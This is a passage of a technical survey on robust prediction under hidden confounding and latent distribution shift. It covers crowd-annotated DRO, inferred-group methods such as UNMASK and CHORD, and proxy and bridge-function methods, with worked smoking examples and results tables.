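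The second experiment used 2,000 New York police stops from 2003 to 2014. A logistic regression used officers' stated observations, such as "furtive movements", to predict whether a stop led to an arrest. The unrecorded factor was the borough. In the training data, 20 per cent of the stops were in Brooklyn and the rest were in Manhattan, while all the test stops were in Brooklyn. Workers read a description of each stop and its result, then wrote which factors they thought had led to the stop and to the arrest or lack of one.

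| Method | Accuracy on rotated digits | Accuracy on Brooklyn stops |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43% | 60.5% |
| DRO without annotations | 41–43% | No gain over ordinary training |
| DRO with shuffled annotations | 42% | No gain over ordinary training |
| DRO with crowd annotations | 48% | 62% |
| DRO with the true factor | 52% | About 64% |

The row without annotations covers two baselines that select subpopulations, one by X and Y and one by X alone. The shuffled row is a control that keeps the loss and the annotations but assigns the annotations to the wrong examples. Its failure shows that the gain came from what the workers wrote about each example.

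The digits are an easy case because a worker who knows the correct digit can usually see the rotation. The police data are closer to the hospital's problem because a worker can't see the borough in a list of observations. The gain on the police data is only 1.5 percentage points.

It is also unclear whether the workers in the police experiment added knowledge about Brooklyn or only passed on recorded information. Srivastava and colleagues predicted the borough from the recorded features with 61.3 per cent accuracy. Adding the words of the annotations raised this to 64.8 per cent, but adding the arrest result instead raised it to 65.9 per cent, and the workers had seen that result. They had also seen each person's race and gender, which the arrest model did not use.

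When Srivastava and colleagues shuffled between 2 and 75 per cent of the annotations, accuracy on both datasets fell roughly in proportion to the share shuffled. For the digits, shuffling all the annotations lowered accuracy from 48 to 42 per cent, which averages about 0.6 percentage points for every 10 per cent of annotations shuffled.

### Reweighting compared with intervention

Anchor regression can't detect the shift in the misreporting example because the average residual is zero in both groups, so it returns least squares for every λ. Misreporting changes how X₁ relates to Y, which can't be represented in a linear model where A only adds to the other variables. Reweighting needs no linear causal model, and the same objective applies to classifiers and other losses. It also covers a clinic that selects patients by their measurements, which can change the distribution of X given A, while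 an intervention on A leaves that distribution unchanged.

However, reweighting covers only populations already present in the training data. If A is either 1 or −1 for every patient, its second moment is 1 in every subpopulation, while anchor regression with λ = 5 protects against shifts that raise it to as much as 6. If A is Gaussian with variance 1, some subpopulations have a second moment of 6, but the largest contains only about 4 per cent of the patients, or about 20 people in a hospital with 500 patients.

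Anchor regression can prepare for larger shifts because it extrapolates the linear relationships fitted to all 500 patients. Its guarantee fails if the effect of smoking levels off or accelerates among patients who smoke more heavily than those the hospital treated. An analyst therefore has more reason to reweight when expecting a different mix of familiar patients. Predicting for more extreme patients requires assuming linearity or making some other assumption about patients outside the data.

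### Group definitions written by a language model

A language model could do the crowdworkers' job. *Mitigating Hidden Confounding by Progressive Confounder Imputation via Large Language Models* (2025), which aims to estimate treatment effects, uses a language model to name an unrecorded confounder and suggest its type of distribution. A separate procedure fills in the values, because language models asked for them directly often give degenerate or collapsed outputs on tabular data. In an extreme case, a model might label every patient a non-smoker.

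Other recent work uses group labels instead of free text. Group DRO minimises the loss on the group where it is highest, where a group combines a class with an attribute, such as waterbirds photographed on land. Researchers judge the result by worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any group. *ProME* (2026) notes that Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, and that these labels can be costly or infeasible to collect.

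*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to define groups for text classifiers. The model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The method keeps patterns that are associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. A language model then edits texts to remove each remaining pattern while preserving the meaning, and the method keeps the pattern only if the classifier's predictions change. Finally, the method retrains the classifier's last layer on data balanced across the resulting groups.

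They tested this on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, with 16 groups defined by toxicity and eight demographic identities. The method selected ten patterns from 1,695 proposals. These recovered six of the eight identities but missed "male" and "female". The language model BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0 per cent with ordinary training to 71.8 per cent, while its average accuracy fell from 92.6 to 91.0 per cent. An earlier study using hand-labelled groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1 per cent.

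Without checking, the language model's proposed patterns gave only 65.1 per cent accuracy, less than the 68.2 per cent from simple word statistics that had passed the same statistical filter. Including one pattern that failed the strictest test lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, which is within the variation between the three training runs. The benefit also depended on the retraining method, and with one alternative the word statistics did better than the language model's patterns.

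### Groups inferred from several representations

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, infer groups without group labels or written definitions. Their method, CHORD, uses several existing neural networks to represent the training examples as vectors. In each representation, it finds the examples that lie closer to another class's average than to their own. These may belong to a minority group, such as waterbirds on land.

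CHORD then tests each proposed split in the representation of the model it is correcting. It shrinks the features that separate the two sides and keeps the examples that return to their own class. When it retrains the last layer, it samples these examples more often. The worst-group accuracies on five benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | CHORD | Group DRO with true group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
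| Waterbirds (bird photographs) | 72.6% | 93.1% | 91.4% |
| CelebA (hair colour in portraits) | 47.2% | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI (relations between sentences) | 68.1% | 75.3% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.1% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 31.2% | 71.4% | 74.5% |

CHORD beat Group DRO on three of the five. But the two methods train the classifier differently, so CHORD's inferred groups weren't necessarily better than the true ones.

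Comparisons like this one can use group labels indirectly. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that all the methods it compares, including those trained without group labels, rely on these labels for selecting the final model. Li and colleagues always use CHORD's last training checkpoint, so they don't need group labels to choose one.

Their tests with wrong groups are more informative about noise. On CelebA, replacing the splits from all six outside networks with random splits of the same size lowered worst-group accuracy from 89.1 to 75.3 per cent. Using only the target model's own representation gave 84.3 per cent, so random groups appear worse than no outside groups. In a separate test with one outside network, a fully random split lowered accuracy from 85.9 to 77.1 per cent without the check in the target representation, but only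 to 83.4 per cent with it.

*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025), another method that infers groups, kept high worst-group accuracy as long as fewer than 10 per cent of the group labels were randomised. Low rates of label error may therefore matter less for these methods than the linear decline in the crowdworker experiments suggests.

Li and colleagues also tried machine-written descriptions, captioning the CelebA portraits with a vision-language model. Adding these captions as a representation improved worst-group accuracy by 1.5 points over the target model's own representation.

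CHORD and UNMASK both find groups using information in the inputs. An image's background and a comment's words are part of the input, but a patient's measurements may reveal little about smoking. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their programs cannot express hidden or semantic shortcuts. These methods could find subgroups on which the hospital's model already performs poorly, but they could not supply information about smoking that the files lack.

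### Guarding against wrong group labels

An analyst can also optimise over many possible labellings instead of relying on one. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) considers data in which only some examples have group labels. Its method, Worst-off DRO, minimises the loss under the worst-case assignment of the missing labels, chosen from a set of plausible assignments. If the set contains the true assignment, this loss is an upper bound on the Group DRO loss with the true labels, which methods that use a single set of guessed groups do not provide.

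*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) applies the same principle to fairness constraints when any label may be wrong. One of its methods uses the probability of each kind of labelling error, which an analyst can estimate from a validation sample. A hospital could then train one model to work for every set of labels consistent with its annotators' error rates. Less accurate annotators make this set larger, and the hospital may have to give up more average accuracy as a result.

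## When do proxies identify the best predictor for a new population?

Robust methods prepare a model for many possible populations because the analyst doesn't know which one it will be used on. If the clinic already has records, the hospital can look for the best predictor for that clinic alone. Even if those records don't include outcomes yet, the clinic's measurements and proxies can show how its patients differ. Targeted anchor regression also targets one population, but it requires a linear model and a stated mean and covariance. The methods below estimate the change from the clinic's records and allow nonlinear relationships.

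They assume latent shift, meaning that a hidden variable U, such as smoking, has a different distribution at the clinic, while X, Y and W keep the same distributions among people who share a value of U. Alabdulmohsin, Chiou and colleagues (2022) developed a method for this case in *Adapting to Latent Subgroup Shifts via Concepts and Proxies*. Two older assumptions are covariate shift, where P(Y | X) stays the same, and label shift, where P(X | Y) stays the same. Both generally fail when U influences X and Y, because a patient with given measurements is then more likely to be a smoker at one site than at the other.

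### A hidden group and one imperfect proxy

Suppose that 20 per cent of the hospital's patients smoke (U = 1), and that smoking affects three recorded variables:

| Probability of | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Stained teeth (W = 1) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Persistent cough (X = 1) | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Later heart disease (Y = 1) | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Within each group the three are unrelated. If a share q of the clinic's patients smoke, the share with stained teeth is 0.8q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.5q. If 60 per cent of the clinic's patients have stained teeth, q is 0.6. A share below 30 or above 80 per cent would show that the assumptions are wrong, but a share in between does not confirm them.

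To predict disease, the analyst reweights the two groups. At the hospital, a patient with a cough smokes with probability 1/3, so the risk of disease is 0.23. Smokers are three times as common at the clinic and non-smokers half as common. Multiplying 1/3 by 3 and 2/3 by 0.5, then rescaling so that the results sum to one, gives probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The risk for a clinic patient with a cough is therefore 0.40. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues give the general formula:

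P_new(Y | X) ∝ Σ_u P(Y | X, u)·P(u | X)·P_new(u)/P(u)

If stained teeth were equally common among smokers and non-smokers, the share of clinic patients with stained teeth would be the same for every q, and the analyst could not recover q from W. If the probabilities of stained teeth in the two groups differ only slightly, the estimate of q is imprecise. With 400 clinic patients, its standard error is about 0.05 when the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3, but 0.25 when they are 0.55 and 0.45.

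### The rank and completeness conditions

When U and W have several categories, the same calculation becomes a system of linear equations:

P_new(W) = P(W | U)·P_new(U)

Each column of the matrix P(W | U) is the distribution of W for one value of U. The system has a unique solution if no column is a linear combination of the others, which means that the rank of the matrix equals the number of categories of U. W therefore needs at least as many categories as U.

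It isn't enough for the columns to differ. *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (Iglesias-Alonso, Schur and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three hidden groups, whose distributions of W are (0.23, 0.46, 0.31), (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). The distribution for group 1 is 0.3 times that for group 2 plus 0.7 times that for group 3. A population with group shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 therefore has the same distribution of W as one with shares of 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17. But the probability of the outcome under the same treatment is 0.39 in the first population and 0.367 in the second, and we can't tell which probability is right from any amount of data on W.

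For continuous variables, the corresponding condition is called completeness. *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues, 2024) states it for X and a further observed variable C. If a function g(U) averages zero at every value of X and C, then g must be zero everywhere. A nonzero g with this property would describe a difference in U that could not be detected from X and C.

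### Learning how the proxy depends on U

The hospital never recorded smoking, so it can't simply tabulate stained teeth among smokers. A validation sample would supply these probabilities. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues instead recover them from the other recorded variables, building on the work of Kuroki and Pearl. The hospital in the example can observe these shares of its patients:

| | All | Stained teeth | Disease | Disease and stained teeth |
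|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1 | 0.400 | 0.180 | 0.104 |
| Patients with a cough | 0.360 | 0.168 | 0.084 | 0.0552 |

Let A be the matrix formed by the left two columns and B the matrix formed by the right two. The eigenvalues of A⁻¹B are 0.5 and 0.1, the disease rates of the two groups. The left eigenvectors, scaled to start with 1, are (1, 0.8) and (1, 0.3), and their second entries are the groups' probabilities of stained teeth. This works because B contains the same sums over smokers and non-smokers as A, with each group's term multiplied by its disease rate. The calculation doesn't show which group smokes, but the predictor is the same either way.

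The method needs at least as many free numbers in the table as there are unknowns in the model. The table has seven free numbers, and the model has seven unknowns: the share of smokers and three probabilities for each group. If a cough also affected the risk of disease directly, there would be nine unknowns, too many to calculate from the table. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues therefore require a "concept" variable C that carries the whole effect of X on Y within each hidden group. If X is an X-ray, C might be a doctor's summary of it. Among patients with the same C, X and Y are then related only through U, so the same calculation works.

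The clinic only has to supply X. In the example, 48 per cent of its patients have a cough, and solving 0.3 + 0.3q = 0.48 gives q = 0.6 again. But U must be discrete, and the analyst must know how many categories it has. With continuous measurements, the exact calculation requires density estimates that are difficult to make, so Alabdulmohsin and colleagues fit a latent-variable model instead. *Prediction under Latent Subgroup Shifts with High-dimensional Observations* (2023) reports that such estimators scale poorly to complex data, even when U is categorical, and proposes a different kind of latent-variable model.

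### Bridge functions

Tsai and colleagues avoid estimating P(W | U) by using a bridge function, which they adapt from research on hidden confounding, including the work of Miao and colleagues. The function gives each value of the proxy a score, chosen so that the average score in each hidden group equals the group's average outcome. In the example, the scores are 0.66 for stained teeth and −0.14 for unstained teeth. The average score for smokers is 0.8 × 0.66 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 0.5, and the average for non-smokers is 0.1. These match the two groups' disease rates.

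The hospital can find these scores without knowing who smokes. Among its patients with a cough, 46.7 per cent have stained teeth and 23.3 per cent develop the disease. Among those without a cough, 36.25 per cent have stained teeth and 15 per cent develop the disease. These percentages give two equations for the two scores. At the clinic, 67.5 per cent of patients with a cough have stained teeth, so their average score is 0.675 × 0.66 − 0.325 × 0.14 = 0.40, the correct risk.

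If X affects Y directly, the scores may depend on X, so patients with and without a cough no longer give two equations for the same scores. Tsai and colleagues offer two solutions:

- **A concept variable.** Both sites record X, W and C, and the scores depend on W and C. U may then be continuous.
- **Several source domains.** Several hospitals with different distributions of U record X, W and Y, and the clinic records X and W. Each hospital supplies one equation for every value of X.

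With several source domains, a full guarantee of identification requires a discrete U. The number of source domains and the number of proxy categories must each be at least the number of categories of U. Tsai and colleagues show that a finite number of domains isn't enough for a continuous U, because each domain provides only one weighted average over U for each value of X. An error in the bridge function can average to zero in every source domain and still affect predictions in a new domain. They expect this error to shrink as domains are added if the relationships are smooth.

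In a simulation with a two-valued U and three source domains, the bridge method did better than every other adaptation method tested. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Task | Pooled training, no adaptation | Best other method | Bridge function | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.943 |
| 2 | 0.894 | 0.916 | 0.932 | 0.943 |
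| 3 | 0.848 | 0.848 | 0.857 | 0.888 |

Tsai and colleagues also tested both versions on chest X-rays, where the model had to recognise patients with no abnormal finding. They resampled the data to change how this label related to the patient's sex, and used age as the proxy. The version with a concept variable, taken from the radiologist's report, recovered much of the accuracy lost to the shift. The version with two source domains did no better than similar models trained only on source data.

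Tsai and colleagues suggest that there may have been too few source domains, or that the domains differed too little. U equalled 1 in 10 per cent of one source and 20 per cent of the other. To predict for a population where U equals 1 in 90 per cent, a linear extrapolation would weight the sources by −7 and 8. If both sources have the same sampling error, these weights multiply it by more than ten.

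### Transferring a causal effect

Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues also use several source domains, but they estimate the causal effect of X on Y in the new population, meaning the distribution Y would have if everyone there received the same X. A predictor instead gives the distribution of Y among the people who have that X. In their graph, the domain E influences U, and U influences X, Y and W. X and W may both affect Y, but they must be connected to each other only through U, and the domain must not affect W or Y directly. The domain may affect X directly, which the methods of Alabdulmohsin and Tsai do not allow.

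Identification requires data on X, Y and W from the source domains, but only W from the new population. Suppose that half the patients at a second hospital smoke. Among its patients with a cough, 63.3 per cent have stained teeth and 36.7 per cent develop the disease. At the original hospital, the figures were 46.7 and 23.3 per cent. The line through these two points has a slope of 0.8 and gives a disease rate of 34 per cent at the clinic's overall share of stained teeth, 60 per cent. The same calculation for patients without a cough also gives 34 per cent, so coughing has no causal effect on the disease. It still predicts the disease, with a risk of 40 per cent for clinic patients who cough and 28 per cent for those who don't.

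The general result for discrete variables is

P_new(y | do(x)) = P(y | E, x)·P(W | E, x)†·P_new(W)

Here P(y | E, x) lists the outcome rates in the source domains, P(W | E, x) has one column for each domain, and † denotes a pseudoinverse. The proof writes both source quantities in terms of U:

P(y | E, x) = P(y | U, x)·P(U | E, x) and P(W | E, x) = P(W | U)·P(U | E, x)

After we merge any redundant categories of W, the unknown P(U | E, x) cancels, leaving P(y | U, x)·P(W | U)⁻¹. Multiplying this by P_new(W) = P(W | U)·P_new(U) cancels P(W | U) and gives P(y | U, x)·P_new(U), the usual formula for a causal effect after adjusting for U.

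The result requires that, for every x, the rank of P(W | E, x) be at least the number of hidden categories. X and Y may also be continuous, and the analyst can divide a continuous proxy into categories if the rank condition still holds.

Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues propose two estimators. The first fits all the probabilities in the graph by maximum likelihood, including those that involve U. The data may not determine every hidden probability, but the estimated effect still converges to the right value. The second inserts observed frequencies into the formula. It is faster and gives confidence intervals, but it can return values outside the range from 0 to 1, so they clip the results to that range.

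In simulations with two source domains and 20,000 observations, the average absolute error was 0.040 for maximum likelihood and 0.058 for the frequency estimator. With three domains and 25,000 observations, both errors were about 0.025. Errors grew as P(W | E, x) came closer to violating the rank condition. An analyst can estimate from the data how close it is to a violation and treat the affected results as unreliable.

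Real data came from hotel searches on Expedia, a travel website. X was a hotel's position in the list, Y was whether the user clicked on it, and W was its price range. Each hotel formed a domain, with 25 as sources and 18 as targets. Expedia had shown some users the hotels in random order, which provided a benchmark for the causal effect of being listed first:

| Method | Average absolute error |
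|---|---|
| Proxy formula | 0.044 |
| Source data, no adjustment | 0.051 |
| Source data, adjusting for price | 0.053 |
| Target hotel's own data, adjusting for price | 0.075 |
| Target hotel's own data, no adjustment | 0.080 |

The gain over unadjusted source data is small, at 0.007. The method also assumes that price and position are related only through U. Expedia's ranking algorithm is unknown, and if it uses price directly, this assumption fails.

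### Proxies that cannot separate some hidden values

If stained teeth are equally common among light and heavy smokers, P(W | U) has two identical columns and the rank condition fails. In *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026) ask when the analyst can still find the best predictor for the new population, E_new[Y | X]. They group values of U that give the same distribution of W into classes. Here, light and heavy smokers form one class and non-smokers form another.

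Their main requirement is that the source domains differ enough in their mix of classes. For each x, the matrix of these mixes must have rank equal to the number of classes. Two hospitals with different shares of smokers are enough for two classes, even if U has many more values. The distributions of W in the classes must also be linearly independent, which rules out the three-group example above. The last main condition, compatibility, is that a single set of average outcomes for the classes reproduces the outcomes in every source domain.

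Many bridge functions may then fit the source data, but they all give the same prediction for the new population. Because the source mixes have full rank, the new population's mix is a weighted sum of them, possibly with negative weights. The new population's distribution of W given X is the same weighted sum of the source distributions. So two bridge functions with equal averages in every source domain also have equal averages in the new population.

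This argument shows that the prediction is unique, but for it to be correct, compatibility must also hold in the new population. Rahiminasab and colleagues state compatibility only for the source domains. Suppose 30 per cent of light smokers and 70 per cent of heavy smokers develop the disease, and both groups are equally likely to cough. If half the smokers at every site are heavy smokers, the average risk among smokers is still 0.5, and the predicted risk of 0.40 for clinic patients with a cough is right. If instead all the clinic's smokers are heavy smokers, the true risk is 0.55. The source data and the clinic's records of X and W are identical in the two cases, so no method could distinguish them without outcomes from the clinic or a better proxy.

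The guarantee therefore also requires either that people in the same class with the same X have the same average outcome, or that the mix within each class is the same at every site. Rahiminasab and colleagues list outcome differences within a class as a failure case because a bridge function may then not exist. In the example, however, a bridge function exists and fits both hospitals perfectly, so the failure can't be detected from the source data.

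### Tests with imperfect proxies

Rahiminasab and colleagues also developed PQAL (Proximal Quasi-Bayesian Active Learning) for cases where each proxy value, such as an expert's assessment, costs money. It collects proxy values for the records where the distribution of W given X is most uncertain, then adjusts the bridge function using a few outcomes from the new population.

They compared it with the method of Tsai and colleagues and with ordinary training on the source data plus a few target outcomes. Three of the five datasets used real or standard benchmark inputs, but U, W and Y were simulated in all of them. The mean squared errors at the largest shift were:

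| Dataset | Ordinary training with a few target outcomes | Tsai and colleagues | PQAL | With all target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, continuous proxy | 0.728 | 1.093 | 0.402 | 0.197 |
| Simulation, discrete proxy | 0.279 | 0.411 | 0.222 | 0.110 |
| dSprites (images of shapes) | 1.256 | 1.071 | 0.946 | 0.449 |
| IHDP (premature infants) | 0.086 | 0.110 | 0.067 | 0.066 |
| Folktables (US census records) | 0.158 | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.128 |

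Across five datasets and five shift sizes, PQAL had a lower error than the method of Tsai and colleagues in 23 of 25 comparisons. The exceptions were the smallest shifts on dSprites and IHDP.

These results provide little evidence about the identification theorem. PQAL received outcomes for two of every five records it requested, while the method of Tsai and colleagues used only proxies from the new population. The comparison didn't include PQAL without those outcomes, so it can't separate the effect of the outcomes from that of the theory. Ordinary training with a few outcomes also beat the method of Tsai and colleagues at the largest shift on three of the datasets.

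The tests also fall outside the theorem's conditions. The discrete simulation has four proxy classes but only two source domains, so the required rank of four is impossible. In both simulations and dSprites, the two source domains are nearly identical, with U averaging 0.33 in one and 0.35 in the other. PQAL's lower errors are therefore better evidence that collecting some outcomes from the new population helps than that imperfect proxies can identify the best predictor.

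### Comparison with the linear two-proxy method

The methods need different data and give different results:

| Method | Training data | Data from the new population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-proxy anchor regression | X, Y and two proxies | None | Linear predictor with a worst-case guarantee |
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | X, Y, W and C | X | Best predictor |
| Tsai and colleagues, with a concept | X, Y, W and C | X, W and C | Best predictor |
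| Tsai and colleagues, several domains | X, Y and W from each domain | X and W | Best predictor |
| Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues | X, Y and W from each domain | W | Causal effect |
| Rahiminasab and colleagues | X, Y and W from each domain | X and W, plus some Y in PQAL | Best predictor, if the class averages carry over |

With several domains, the domain label serves as the second proxy. In the smoking example, the slope of 0.8 is the difference between the hospitals' disease rates divided by the difference between their rates of stained teeth. This is the instrumental-variable estimate with the hospital label as the instrument for W, the same correction that cancels noise in the two-proxy method. It has a similar weakness. If dentists at the second hospital record stained teeth at a rate 10 percentage points higher among both smokers and non-smokers, the slope falls to 0.5 and the predicted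 risk for clinic patients with a cough falls from 0.40 to 0.34.

Like targeted anchor regression, the latent-shift methods that use W from the new population need W to be related to the unobserved cause in the same way there as in the training data. If the clinic's dentists recorded stained teeth in 40 per cent of non-smokers instead of 30, an analyst using the hospital's probabilities would estimate that 68 per cent of the clinic's patients smoke and predict a risk of 0.42.

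Like reweighting, latent-shift methods require every hidden group at the clinic to appear in the training data. But unlike anchor regression, they can handle a hidden variable that changes how X relates to Y, such as misreporting in the earlier example of patient self-reports.

That example also shows how much error can rise when a predictor is chosen for the wrong population. The best linear predictor for a clinic where 80 per cent of patients misreport has an error of 0.97 there, compared with 1.33 for the most cautious reweighted model. If only 5 per cent misreport, as at the hospital, the clinic predictor's error rises to 3.03, while the cautious model's stays at 1.33.
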